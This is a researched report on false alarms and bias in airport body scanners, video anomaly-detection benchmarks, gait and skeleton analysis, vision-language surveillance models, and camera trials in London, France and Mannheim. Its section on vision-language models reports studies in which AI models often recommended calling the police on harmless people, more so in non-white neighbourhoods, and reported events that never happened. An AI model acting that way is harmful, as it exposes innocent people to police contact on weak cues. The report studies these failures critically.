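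The TSA has in effect accepted that scanning a traveller on the wrong sex setting can cause an alarm. In June 2022 it clarified that officers could repeat a scan on the other setting if a traveller explained an alarm in the chest or groin. Officials told GAO that this should make pat-downs caused by a traveller's anatomy less likely. But a second scan helps only people whose whole body fits the other setting, and they have to discuss their sex with an officer at a checkpoint.

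### Turbans, hair and clothing

The many layers of wound cloth in a turban can scatter the scanner's waves and obscure the outline of the head. GAO reported in 2014 that the software had a higher false alarm rate when people wore turbans or wigs. This is the only published measurement for any religious dress, and it may not apply to a close-fitting headscarf. GAO had to withhold the figures, so the increase could be slight or very large. A representative of the Sikh Coalition, an American civil rights group, told Congress in 2019 that Sikhs were "virtually guaranteed" extra screening because of their turbans. There is no published count to check this claim against.

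The evidence on natural hair is almost entirely testimony. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that scanners often gave false alarms for hairstyles popular among Black women. An officer in Texas said that the machines alarmed more on Black women because many had thick hair, braids or dreadlocks. The TSA warned on its website that hairpieces, extensions, ponytails, buns and braids could set off alarms. In 2018 the agency had asked vendors how to improve screening of hair and headwear in compliance with the Civil Rights Act, which suggests that it knew of a problem.

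ProPublica also asked readers about hair searches and received 720 responses, from 313 people who identified as white only, 311 as Black only and 96 as other ethnicities. The responses can't be used to work out who is searched more often, because people chose whether to reply and ProPublica had asked specifically about searches. Most of the Black women who responded found the searches intrusive, while most of the white women didn't mind them or thought them a minor annoyance. Complaints to the TSA of racial discrimination in hair searches rose from 73 in 2017 to 105 in 2018, though growing publicity may explain the increase.

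Toni Moss, a white woman who flew about four times a month, said that officers searched her hair only when she left it curly, and never when she had straightened it. Her account is evidence that the scanner may react to hair itself, because it compares the same traveller with both hairstyles, though it relies on her memory. A senior TSA official, also a white woman, said that her hair was searched on every trip and that the searches were not discriminatory. If thick or curly hair sets off the scanner whatever the traveller's race, Black women would still be searched more often, because more of them have such hair.

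Officers may also search hair that they think could hide something, even without an alarm, and better scanner software wouldn't prevent those searches. Jazzmen Knoderer, a Black woman, told ProPublica that officers searched her at three airports between 2012 and 2014 before she had gone through any scanner.

Officers at another airport told GAO that baggy clothes and sequins could also set off alarms. This is plausible because folds of cloth and shiny decorations can reflect or scatter the waves, but nobody has published alarm rates for different clothes. Travellers can usually avoid such alarms by dressing differently, unless they wear loose clothes for religious or medical reasons. An officer who pats down a baggy sleeve after an alarm is checking whether something is in it, whereas SPOT's checklist treated "improper attire" as a sign of intent.

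### Prostheses, larger bodies and raised arms

An artificial limb or insulin pump is a real object on the body, so an alarm for it is not a technical error. The officer has to check it because it can hide something, and the traveller can't leave it at home. Officers and disability groups told GAO that people with prostheses and medical conditions could face extra screening, but there are no published alarm rates for these travellers.

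GAO reported in 2014 that, in laboratory tests, the false alarm rate was higher for overweight and obese people than for people with a normal body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. It again withheld the rates. Roughly seven in ten American adults are overweight or obese, so the difference cannot be explained by the group being small. A detector can treat most people's bodies as unusual if its model of a normal body is narrower than the population, or if larger bodies produce reflections that are harder to interpret.

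Some disabled people can't use a body scanner because they can't stand still with their arms above their heads. TSA officials said they screen these travellers mainly with the walk-through metal detector. Disability groups told GAO that wheelchair users who couldn't use the scanner had to have a pat-down, sometimes after a long wait for an officer of the same gender. The TSA did not track these waits, so their usual length is unknown.

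### What GAO found in 2022

In November 2022 GAO published the most complete study of who receives extra screening at American checkpoints. Its staff visited four airports (Los Angeles, Atlanta, and O'Hare and Midway in Chicago), held 12 discussion groups with randomly chosen officers, and interviewed seven organisations representing religious, transgender, disabled and other travellers.

GAO interviewed supervisors at four airports and 12 groups of officers. Supervisors at every airport and officers in every group had seen the scanners alarm frequently on transgender travellers, people with religious headwear or people with coarse hair. All seven organisations GAO interviewed said that the TSA's screening could refer some groups for additional screening more often than others. Officers have little reason to exaggerate faults in their own equipment, so their agreement with its critics is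 somewhat more credible. But GAO cautioned that its interviews could not represent all airports, and frequent alarms on one group are hard to judge without knowing how often the scanners alarm on everyone else.

The TSA could not make that comparison because it did not collect nationwide data on the number of alarms, where on the body they occurred, how many pat-downs followed or who received them. GAO had already noted in 2014 that the scanners were required to record how many people they scanned, how many they flagged and where on the body, but that headquarters did not collect the results. Officials cited limited resources, privacy and doubts about reliability, although officials at two airports thought collecting some of the data was feasible.

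GAO made four recommendations, and DHS accepted them all. The first two were that the TSA collect data on referrals and use them to assess whether its screening complied with its own rules against discrimination. The other two concerned complaints. As of October 2023, GAO considered the first recommendation partially addressed and the second still open. The TSA had begun using a form that recorded the cause of any extra screening and whether the traveller wore a head covering or used a wheelchair. Those details could allow a comparison between groups, but GAO had not received the data by mid-October 2023.

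### The software without a button

In March 2022, TSA (2022) announced scanner software that would work without a male or female setting. Congress had provided $18.6 million to complete and install it, and the agency promised that it would halve false alarms and improve detection. The TSA planned to start installation that year but did not hire Leidos, an American technology company, to upgrade more than 1,000 scanners until February 2023. *Leidos to upgrade TSA's security screening software* (Baker, 2023) describes the new software as an algorithm based on artificial intelligence. The TSA finished installing it at about 340 airports in June 2023.

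Removing the button is difficult because software with one setting has to accept every combination of chest and groin as normal and still notice an object hidden there. Groin pat-downs increased in preliminary tests at two airports. TSA officials told GAO that they had fixed the problem and that later tests found no statistically significant increase, but this does not show that pat-downs decreased.

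The main published result comes from GAO's testimony to Congress in October 2023, which reported that 25% to 27% of passengers at about 20 airports received a pat-down that May and June. The TSA put the figure for fiscal 2022 at about 52%, so the drop is close to the promised half. But passengers are also patted down because they are randomly selected, refuse the scanner or leave objects in their pockets, so these figures are not false alarm rates. The TSA has said separately that false alarms fell by 50%, but it has not published the rates.

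If passengers were patted down at random at the older rate of 52%, about one in seven would be patted down on three trips in a row. A traveller's report of a few consecutive pat-downs is therefore weak evidence that a machine is reacting to their body. Repeated alarms at the same place, such as the hair or groin, are stronger evidence.

The overall rate can fall while the gap between groups widens, as it did with the stricter threshold in the imaginary crowd, so a lower overall rate does not show that every group benefited. The TSA has not published before-and-after rates for turban wearers, Black women, transgender people or people with prostheses.

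Until February 2025, travellers who set off a scanner alarm could ask for an officer who matched their gender identity. The TSA then began assigning officers to pat-downs by the biological sex of both officer and traveller, according to internal documents described in an Associated Press story carried by WSB-TV. It did this to comply with an executive order recognising only two sexes. In May 2025 it also replaced "gender" with "sex" throughout its regulations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations* (2025). Neither change concerned the scanner software, but a transgender woman whose scan sets off an alarm may now be searched by a man, so each remaining false alarm can do more harm than before.

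### Why officers check what the scanner cannot clear

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with plastic explosives in his underwear. The attack failed, and the TSA sped up its purchase of scanners because metal detectors can't find such a bomb. His hiding place is also a reason for the software to keep checking the groin. The TSA says it searches hair for explosives and bomb components, though it would not tell ProPublica whether it had ever found a weapon there.

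If officers always let through turbans, thick hair or prostheses that the scanner could not clear, an attacker could hide a bomb in one. That is a strong reason for some kind of check, whoever the traveller is, but it doesn't prove that the check has to be a pat-down or that pat-downs work well. When an officer finds nothing, either the alarm was false or the officer missed the object. GAO found in 2014 that almost half the airports with scanners had reported no results over two years from the drills meant to test whether officers miss objects.

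The TSA already accepts some gaps in scanner coverage. Travellers who appear to be 12 or younger, or 75 or older, may use the metal detector instead, so the agency weighs the burden of a search against the risk in some cases.

### Checks that involve less touching

Travellers with loose headwear, including turbans, can ask to pat it down themselves. An officer then passes a hand-held metal detector over the headwear and swabs the traveller's hands to test for traces of explosives, which might be on their fingers if they had touched a bomb under the cloth. This avoids having a stranger touch a religious article, but the traveller still has to stop after every alarm.

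Disabled travellers can ask a service called TSA Cares, 72 hours before a flight, for an officer with extra training to help them through the checkpoint. They go through the same screening as anyone else, with more explanation and support. The service received about 25,100 requests in 2021, roughly one for every 22,000 passengers screened. The requests were most often for autistic travellers. Specialists at one airport told GAO that transgender travellers may avoid asking for help because they don't want to attract attention.

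## What do camera systems learn to call abnormal movement?

Camera software that looks for abnormal behaviour usually learns what is normal from hours of ordinary video. Researchers compare detectors by how well they pick out events that annotators have labelled abnormal in a set of test videos, called a benchmark. The labels therefore affect which detectors score well, and several benchmarks label people as abnormal when they were only getting around in a less common way.

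### How researchers train and test a detector

A benchmark for video anomaly detection usually includes training videos of ordinary scenes and test videos that also contain unusual events. Annotators mark the test frames in which something abnormal happens, and the software gives every test frame an outlier score without access to these marks.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal frame higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Suppose a tenth of the abnormal frames show a wheelchair user. A detector that ranks all the other abnormal frames above every normal one, but scores the wheelchair user like any other passer-by, would get about 0.95. A detector that also ranked the wheelchair user's frames above every normal one would get 1 and look better in a published comparison.

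An operator can't tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms to expect, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, and the number of false alarms also depends on the threshold.

### What the benchmarks label abnormal

The University of California, San Diego (UCSD) lists bikers, skaters, small carts and people walking across the path or on the grass as common anomalies in its videos of campus paths. It says the cameras also recorded a few people in wheelchairs. Nobody staged these events, so the wheelchair users were presumably just on their way somewhere. Later papers that use the footage list wheelchairs among its abnormal events, along with cars and bicycles.

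In *Street Scene* (2019), which introduced another benchmark, Ramachandra and Jones describe the UCSD videos as the most widely used in the field. They list five types of anomaly in them: "bike", "skater", "cart", "walk across" and "other", with no separate category for wheelchairs. They also criticise the videos because software can find every anomaly from a single frame. A detector can therefore do well by reacting to the shape of a wheel, without analysing movement.

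Other benchmarks label a wide range of conduct as abnormal. ShanghaiTech University's web page for a popular one, *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, summarises several older collections, including the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Avenue videos, whose example anomalies carry labels such as "strange action" and "wrong direction". *CHAD* (Danesh Pazho, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2022) describes the Charlotte Anomaly Dataset, for which thirteen actors performed 22 kinds of abnormal behaviour in a car park.

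| Benchmark | Place | Some of the events labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| UCSD | Campus paths | Cycling, skating, using a wheelchair, crossing the path |
| Subway | Station entrance and exit | Loitering, walking in the wrong direction |
| Avenue | Campus avenue | Running, loitering, throwing objects |
| ShanghaiTech | 13 campus scenes | Chasing, brawling |
| Street Scene | Two-lane street | Illegal parking, U-turns, dogs on the pavement |
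| CHAD | Car park | Punching, pickpocketing, running, hopping, falling, sleeping |

Some of the events that camera systems flag as abnormal are crimes, but many have innocent explanations that are more common in some groups than in others. A person who has to rest every few minutes because of pain may seem to loiter, and someone with dementia may walk the wrong way through a station. A person who can't put weight on one foot may hop.

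Movement flagged as "abnormal" can also be a sign that someone needs help. Danesh Pazho and colleagues include fainting among the events a car park system should catch, and a guard alerted to a fall may save a life. But a guard can't tell from an outlier score alone whether the person on the screen needs help or poses a threat.

The labels also depend on the place. MERL's *StreetScene*, the web page for the Street Scene videos, mentions pushing a stroller among the street's activities, while a small cart on the UCSD path is an anomaly. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), on a newer detector, warns that biased data may affect which behaviours count as normal. A detector trained on a street with no wheelchair users cannot learn that they are ordinary.

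### One day on one campus path

In *A Day on Campus*, Mantini, Li and Shah (2020) used 24 hours of video from one camera above a university walkway. They treated walking past as the normal event and estimated that 31,675 people did so. They labelled 721 other events "low frequency". Nine were people riding mobility scooters, and one was a person on a knee scooter, a wheeled support for someone with an injured foot or ankle. The others include 196 people cycling, 141 walking on the grass, 41 with suitcases, 38 having conversations and 14 standing on the walkway.

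A detector that matched these labels perfectly would raise an alarm about every two minutes. All 721 alarms would be correct according to the labels, including two for a bag left behind, a standard security concern, and ten for people using mobility aids.

Mantini and colleagues do not claim that these events are dangerous, and they acknowledge that an extremely unlikely event isn't necessarily more important for surveillance. They prefer the term "low-frequency events" to "anomalies" because they mean that the events are rare, not that they are criminal.

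Their metric nevertheless gives extra weight to the rarest events. They had good reason to replace ordinary accuracy, since a detector that labeled everything normal would be right about 98% of the time. The metric calculates accuracy separately for each kind of event and takes a weighted average. The weights are based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people treat rare outcomes as more likely than they are.

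With the settings the researchers plot, a type of event that makes up a share p of all events has a weight of p^0.2 / (p^0.2 + (1 − p)^0.2). Walking has a share of 0.98 and a weight of 0.68, while the knee scooter has a share of 0.00003 and a weight of 0.11. Walking was 31,675 times as common as the knee scooter but counts only about six times as much. Mobility scooters and the knee scooter together made up 0.03% of the events but account for about 6% of the highest possible score.

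This is a sensible way to test whether software detects rare things. It would be a poor guide for a security manager choosing a product, because software would score higher for flagging the knee scooter than for ignoring it.

Each kind of event was rare, but about 84% of the daytime test frames contained at least one, so an operator would have had something "abnormal" on the screen most of the time. Lighting also caused false alarms. At the threshold that best separated normal from abnormal frames, one autoencoder wrongly flagged 7% of the normal frames by day and 55% at night.

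### People reduced to moving joints

Some detectors discard the picture and keep only a skeleton. Software marks points on each person's body, 17 of them in the Charlotte data, including the shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles. The detector then learns how these points usually move together. This hides faces and takes less computing power than analysing whole images. Danesh Pazho and colleagues also state, as a general advantage of these methods, that "they remove demographic biases".

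A skeleton has no skin colour or hairstyle, so a detector that uses only skeletons cannot learn to react to those traits directly. But a skeleton still includes posture and movement, and many disabilities are visible in these. A limp, a tremor, a stooped back or a stiff arm all change the positions of the joints over time. Age, a demographic characteristic, also affects how people walk.

The skeleton can also remove the explanation for a movement. It records only the body's joints, so a wheelchair disappears, leaving a seated figure that glides without moving its legs. A white cane or a crutch disappears too, but the arm that swings it remains. Someone watching the original video could see why the person moved that way. Skeleton detectors may therefore give these people higher anomaly scores, but this is an inference from how the software works, and nobody seems to have measured it.

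The preparation of the data may also exclude some people. Danesh Pazho and colleagues removed a person from a frame if the software had low confidence in at least nine of the 17 points. An undetected leg affects only two or three points, so an amputation alone would rarely lead to removal. A wheelchair user with a blanket over their legs and one arm out of view comes much closer to the limit. People whom the software often fails to detect contribute less to the model of normal movement, which may then rate them as more abnormal when they are detected.

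In *Action Hints*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed a skeleton detector that can be trained without footage from the place where it will be used. They gave a language model the names of 400 actions and asked which would most typically be normal or abnormal on surveillance video. The model listed walking the dog, reading a newspaper and washing dishes among the normal actions. It listed skydiving, scuba diving, sailing and ice skating among the abnormal ones, though none of these is a threat. The detector then learned what the two groups of actions look like as skeletons.

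Their detector also judges how unusual a movement is by comparing each short piece of it with similar pieces from other people in the scene and from the same person at other times. The comparison with other people could raise the anomaly score of the only person with a limp. The comparison with the person's own movement might protect them, because a steady limp stays similar over time, but it would probably do less for someone whose tics come and go. Tang and colleagues report better results than other skeleton methods on four benchmarks, but these overall results don't show how the detector treats disabled people.

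### When tracking quality gives the answer away

A skeleton detector depends on other software to find people, mark their joints and follow them from frame to frame. Kim and Lim tested how much of a detector's apparent skill comes from this earlier stage in *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (October 2026). They used 564 videos from UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance footage. Of these, 198 showed abuse, assault, fighting or a shooting, and the rest showed ordinary scenes.

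The researchers first trained three simple classifiers on 11 measures of how well the software had observed people, such as its confidence in each detection and how often it lost someone. Although these measures did not describe anyone's behaviour, the classifiers separated violent from ordinary videos with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for classifiers trained on movement. The tracking measures were the most informative, while the software's confidence in the joints was only weakly informative on its own.

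Kim and Lim then selected 148 violent and 148 ordinary videos with similar average observation quality. Movement now distinguished the two groups better than quality alone, scoring 0.73 to 0.78 against 0.59 to 0.73. People's movement therefore did carry information about violence, but less than the original figures suggested. The audit covered one collection, one tracking system and fairly simple descriptions of movement, and more sophisticated detectors might rely less on observation quality.

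The result could matter for people whom the software tracks badly. If it often loses people during fights because they block each other from view, a detector could learn to treat a broken track as a sign of violence. The detector could then also give a higher score to a person on crutches or a woman in a long, loose robe if the software kept losing track of them. This is an inference, and it depends on whether their tracks break in the same way as those of people fighting. Kim and Lim did not compare groups of people.

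### How software measures a walk

Gait analysis describes how a person walks, typically by measuring speed, step length and width, the time each foot spends on the ground, arm swing and the difference between the left and right sides. Clinics can measure these with pressure-sensitive floors or markers on the body. Some camera systems estimate them from the positions of the joints, while others analyse the person's outline directly. One common method averages the outlines from a full walking cycle into a single blurred image.

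Most security research on gait is about recognising known people, which is closer to checking a list than to anomaly detection. But its test results show how easily clothes and luggage disturb the measurement. CASIA-B, a benchmark from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contains footage of 124 people from 11 angles. Each person walked past six times normally, twice carrying a bag and twice in a coat. The software has to match each walk to the right person.

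When CASIA-B was published in 2006, a simple method based on outlines matched about 98% of normal walks seen from the side, but only a third to a half of those with a bag or a coat. GaitSet, a neural network from 2019, matched walks filmed from different angles, which is harder. It was right for 95.0% of normal walks, 87.2% of those with a bag and 70.4% of those with a coat. By 2023, MMGaitFormer, which combines outlines with skeletons, had reached 94.8% for coats.

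These figures show that a coat can change a recorded walk enough to hide the walker's identity, though the later ones show that better software can largely overcome the problem. They don't measure false alarms, but an anomaly detector that used the older measurements might treat a heavy coat as an odd way of walking. Police stopped David Mery at Southwark partly because of his jacket and rucksack, the two kinds of item that CASIA-B tests.

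Illness and injury can change a walk far more. People with Parkinson's disease often take short, shuffling steps and swing one arm less than the other. A stroke can leave someone with a stiff leg that swings outward at each step. Damage to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, causes wide, unsteady steps that can look like drunkenness. Arthritis, multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy, nerve damage and artificial legs also change how people walk.

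Some of these changes resemble supposed signs of a weapon. In the BMJ's light-hearted Christmas issue in 2015, neurologists examined videos in which Vladimir Putin and several other Russian officials barely swung their right arms. Reduced swing on one side can be an early sign of Parkinson's, but the neurologists suggested that these men had picked up the habit in weapons training. American police training material has also described a still arm and a shorter stride on one side as signs of a hidden gun. A camera that measured only arm swing couldn't tell whether the cause was illness, habit or a weapon.

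No published study appears to have tested threat-detection or behaviour-detection software on disabled walkers and compared their false alarm rate with other people's. The argument that such software would flag them more often is therefore based on how the software works.

How often camera systems flag harmless gestures is also unknown. Benchmarks contain examples of punching, slapping and throwing, often performed by actors, and a detector trained on them might react to other fast arm movements. Deaf people signing to each other stand close together and move their hands quickly, and someone with a tic may jerk an arm outward.

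### Asking a model whether a scene looks suspicious

With a vision-language model, which accepts images or video and answers questions in words, an operator can describe what to look for instead of collecting footage of normal days. These models are also trained on a vast range of pictures, so they may recognise a wheelchair or a white cane that never appeared in the footage used to train a detector on one street. That could prevent some of the false alarms described above.

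An early test raised doubts about AI models' judgement. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave three leading models of the time 928 clips from Amazon Ring home cameras. They told each model that the frames showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home, and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether to call the police. Human annotators had found a theft or break-in in 39% of the clips.

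The models rarely labelled a clip as showing a crime, but they often recommended calling the police. For clips with no crime, GPT-4 recommended it in 11.9% of the cases it answered, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude recommended it for about 45% of clips, whether or not they showed a crime. Gemini was more likely to recommend calling the police about a person who came to the door and left at once than about someone who waited there. All three models were more likely to recommend calling the police for clips filmed at night.

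The reasons the models gave resemble the checklist that American airport officers used. Jain and colleagues found phrases such as "looking around nervously", "lurking" and "dressed in dark clothing". The models were no more likely to recommend calling the police when the person on camera had darker skin. But after allowing for the activity and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in whiter neighbourhoods. The clips came from an app where residents share worrying footage, and the models are long out of date, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

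Later tests show how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the question. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fast model, clips of one to three seconds from the ShanghaiTech benchmark. When they asked about behaviour that was "out of the ordinary, unexpected, unsafe", it called almost every clip normal. With one version of the prompt, it found 4.5% of the abnormal three-second clips and raised no false alarms.

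When the researchers added the benchmark's own list of abnormal events to the same prompt, the model found 53% of the abnormal clips, but 19% of its flags were wrong. About 42% of the frames in these test videos are abnormal, which implies it wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the normal clips. At those rates, about 1 flag in 170 would be right on a street where 1 clip in 1,000 was abnormal.

Naming the events turned the task from anomaly detection into event detection. Without a list of events to look for, a model may not flag atypical people, but in this test it also missed nearly everything the operators wanted to find. If operators supply a list, the result depends on what they include. A list that contained "loitering" could again cause the system to flag someone who needs to rest.

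A narrower question doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on videos that showed either a fight or an ordinary scene. The models classified 82% to 86% of the videos correctly, but wrongly reported a fight in 8.5% to 24.5% of the ordinary ones. On a different set of videos, adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy on average but tended to increase false alarms.

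When Benschop and colleagues blurred faces to hide people's identities, false alarms increased for all four models, by 2 to 10.5 percentage points. Replacing each person's whole body with a computer-generated one increased false alarms for three models and reduced them for the fourth. Privacy filters may therefore expose harmless people to more false accusations, even while making those people harder to identify.

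A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" gives the same score to a scene it rates as slightly odd and one it rates as almost certainly abnormal. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) instead based the score on the probability the model assigned to each answer. On UCF-Crime, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%, this raised the share of abnormal footage caught, averaged across four models, from 1.0% to 16.5%.

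This simple change improved the results a lot, but they are still far from what security screening would need. The imaginary detector at the start caught 80% of attackers at the same false alarm rate, and nearly all its flags were false alarms. The four models were fairly small, though, and stronger ones may do considerably better.

Models that analyze video can also report events that never took place. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested systems from 2026 on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to list events such as handcuffing, Taser use and a stop and search, and identify who spoke each line. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events the best system listed, and it attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public.

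These recordings were chosen to be difficult and included many serious incidents, so the error rates may not apply to routine encounters. The systems took less than 39 seconds to process a minute of footage, so they could help police review video that nobody now has time to watch. Mustafa and Husain argue that people must be able to trace every reported event to the footage and contest it. Their annotators did not record the apparent race, gender or age of the people filmed, so the test cannot show which groups' behaviour the systems misreported most.

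## How have behaviour-detecting cameras performed in stations and streets?

Station operators and police forces mostly use event detection rather than anomaly detection. But a camera can't detect some of the things that worry operators most, such as a plan to attack someone or a wish to die, so the software flags visible behaviour that might indicate them, such as lingering, lying down or raising an arm. Harmless people do all of these things, and some, such as rough sleepers, do them every day.

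### London: one station, eleven purposes

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, tested behaviour-detecting software at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. The software analysed images from station cameras that were about 20 years old and sent alerts to supervisors' screens. TfL trained it partly by acting out events in the station, including falls and, with the help of a police firearms officer, someone carrying a gun. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists eleven purposes, from spotting litter to preventing suicide. The software used event detection for all of them, but for several it relied on proxies.

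| What set off an alert | Concern behind it | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | Suicide or accident | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | Suicide or accident | 1,953 |
| Lingering in a marked area for more than 10 minutes | Suicide or accident | 433 |
| Raising the arms | Aggression | 66 |
| Using a wheelchair | Need for help | 59 |

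TfL based some of the time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network, but did not publish how many of the 1,953 people on benches were at risk. Staff acknowledged only 36% of the alerts about people on benches.

TfL replaced its aggression trigger with "arms raised" because it lacked training data for aggression. Staff could also raise their arms to call for help if they couldn't reach their radios. None of the 66 alerts corresponded to reported violence against staff, as the station had none during the trial. Some alerts were probably tests, because TfL included its simulations in the totals.

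The software produced more than 44,000 alerts. It sent about 19,000 to staff in real time, or about 55 a day, and stored the other 25,000 for analysis. Supervisors acknowledged over 60% of the alerts they received and marked only 1% as invalid. "Invalid" meant that the software had misidentified what was on camera, so the 1% does not include accurate alerts about harmless people, such as someone who was fine but had sat on a bench for ten minutes. TfL had a separate category for valid alerts that needed no action, but did not give the number in its review.

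The 1% figure is also hard to reconcile with other results. TfL switched off the trigger for bicycles and e-scooters because it produced many false alerts, partly by confusing e-scooters with children's scooters. That trigger produced 644 alerts, more than 3% of those sent to staff. Supervisors may have ignored many false alerts or marked them as valid. The software automatically closed any alert left unanswered for an hour.

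Fare evasion produced more than 26,000 alerts, more than any other category. Many were for children following a parent through the ticket gates, and these alerts rose sharply at school travel times. TfL fixed this by setting the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. It did not publish how many alerts were for children. Staff had meant to check fare alerts, but there were sometimes more than 300 a day, so TfL set the system to acknowledge them automatically. TfL had agreed with the unions not to send these alerts to station staff, because confronting fare dodgers could lead to violence.

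TfL wanted the wheelchair alerts to help staff assist wheelchair users, who sometimes arrived at Willesden Green without knowing it has no lift. The software was designed to single out disabled people, but it gave the supervisor the reason for each alert and called a member of station staff, not a police officer. The review does not report how many of the 59 alerts were correct, and it gives no figures on whether wheelchair users set off other triggers.

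The software also detected several people who had fallen and needed help. The same trigger flagged people sitting on the platform with their legs over the edge, and rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. TfL described the alerts for rough sleepers and beggars as a chance to monitor the situation remotely and provide care. The review gives no count of alerts for people on the floor. The triggers it does count produced about 12,600 of the 19,000 real-time alerts, and the rest presumably came from people on the floor, litter and a few other triggers.

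TfL has since considered further trials. At Custom House station, a newer system looks for objects on the rails and ignores passing trains, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*. Anyone on the tracks is in danger whatever their reason for being there, so the system doesn't need to use unusual behaviour as a proxy for danger.

### France: the Olympic experiment

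A French law of May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to test behaviour-detecting camera software at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The law prohibited the use of facial recognition and other biometric data, and the tests covered eight specified types of incident. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. The official Comité d'évaluation assessed the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025).

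| Event | Committee's judgement | Examples of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory | Shadows, animals, people standing just outside the area |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | A single step could set off an alert |
| Dense crowd | Broadly satisfactory | Miscounted tightly packed people |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | People walking calmly in the same direction |
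| Abandoned object | Uneven | Benches, puddles, people sitting still |
| Firearm | Uneven | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Car lights, illuminated signs, reflections |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | The pavement, objects the size of a person |

The most serious error for harmless people came in detecting abandoned objects. The software sometimes mistook people sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, for luggage. It also missed a bag's owner if the owner was sitting down, partly hidden by the bag or wearing clothes the colour of the floor. Although the operators were looking for objects rather than odd behaviour, people who have to sit down in a station were still more likely to set off an alert.

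The committee distinguished technical false alarms, in which the software was wrong, from operational ones, in which it was right but nobody needed the alert, such as one about a maintenance worker on the tracks. The published counts show how common both kinds were.

| Operator and period | Events | Alerts | Software wrong | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
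| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden areas | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowds | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Four events | 431 | 45 (10%) | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | All events tested | 37,194 | not counted | 0 |

RATP's software was right about three quarters of the time, but only 14 of its 2,085 alerts, about 1 in 150, mattered to staff. At SNCF, 81 of the 102 correctly identified abandoned objects were cleaning equipment. Each operator used its own definitions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

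Cannes had the worst results. During its 13-day film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced about two alerts a minute, day and night, and one officer per shift handled them. Officers checked 25,639 alerts, and none required anyone to go to the scene. At later events, the city used better-placed cameras and raised the alert threshold, and officers found the alerts more manageable.

The experiment rarely measured what the software missed, because that would have required people to watch the same footage. The committee asked for staged tests, such as leaving a bag or entering a closed area, but mostly did not get them. It is therefore unclear whether operators that reported few false alarms had good software or had set the threshold very high. RATP's setting for sudden crowd movement was so strict that it produced no alerts during the Olympics.

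The committee found no sign that operators had used the software in a discriminatory way. They had chosen stations for their crowds, not for the kind of people who lived nearby, and had trained staff in ethics or data protection. But this finding concerned how operators used the system, not whether false alarm rates differed between groups. France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles discrimination complaints, warned the committee that software might mistake equipment that disabled people need for a prohibited object, but thought that the short list of events reduced such risks.

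In 2025 the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, judged the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also concluded in a report that it was too early to judge. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, Dumortier (2026) notes that neither members of parliament nor the committee thought the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games.

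In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down an extension of the experiment that Parliament had added to a transport security law, because it was not closely enough related to the original bill. The government then included the experiment in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games, and a report by the Assemblée nationale on that bill examined it again.

### Germany: punches, hugs and people on the ground

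Police in Mannheim have been testing software from the Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation, since 2018. The software turns people into stick figures and looks for hitting, kicking and strangling, so it is also a form of event detection. Because real fights are rare, officers act out scripted ones to supply training data.

Markus Müller, a Fraunhofer researcher, described the Mannheim camera system's errors in AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*. He said it at first flagged so many movements that officers switched it off. Later it flagged hugs as strangling. Müller argued that this was not necessarily a problem, since a stranger might hug someone against their will, and that an officer should look and decide. That may be reasonable if the officer only looks at a screen, but the argument makes almost any false alarm seem justified, because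 nearly every gesture can be unwelcome.

By February 2025 the police had connected 40 cameras, according to the state interior ministry's answers in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). The project is due to run until the end of 2026. The ministry described the project's progress as positive but gave no error rate. In a 2023 answer to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, it had called the results very reliable but acknowledged that staff still did the detecting and that nobody had experience of using the software in live operation.

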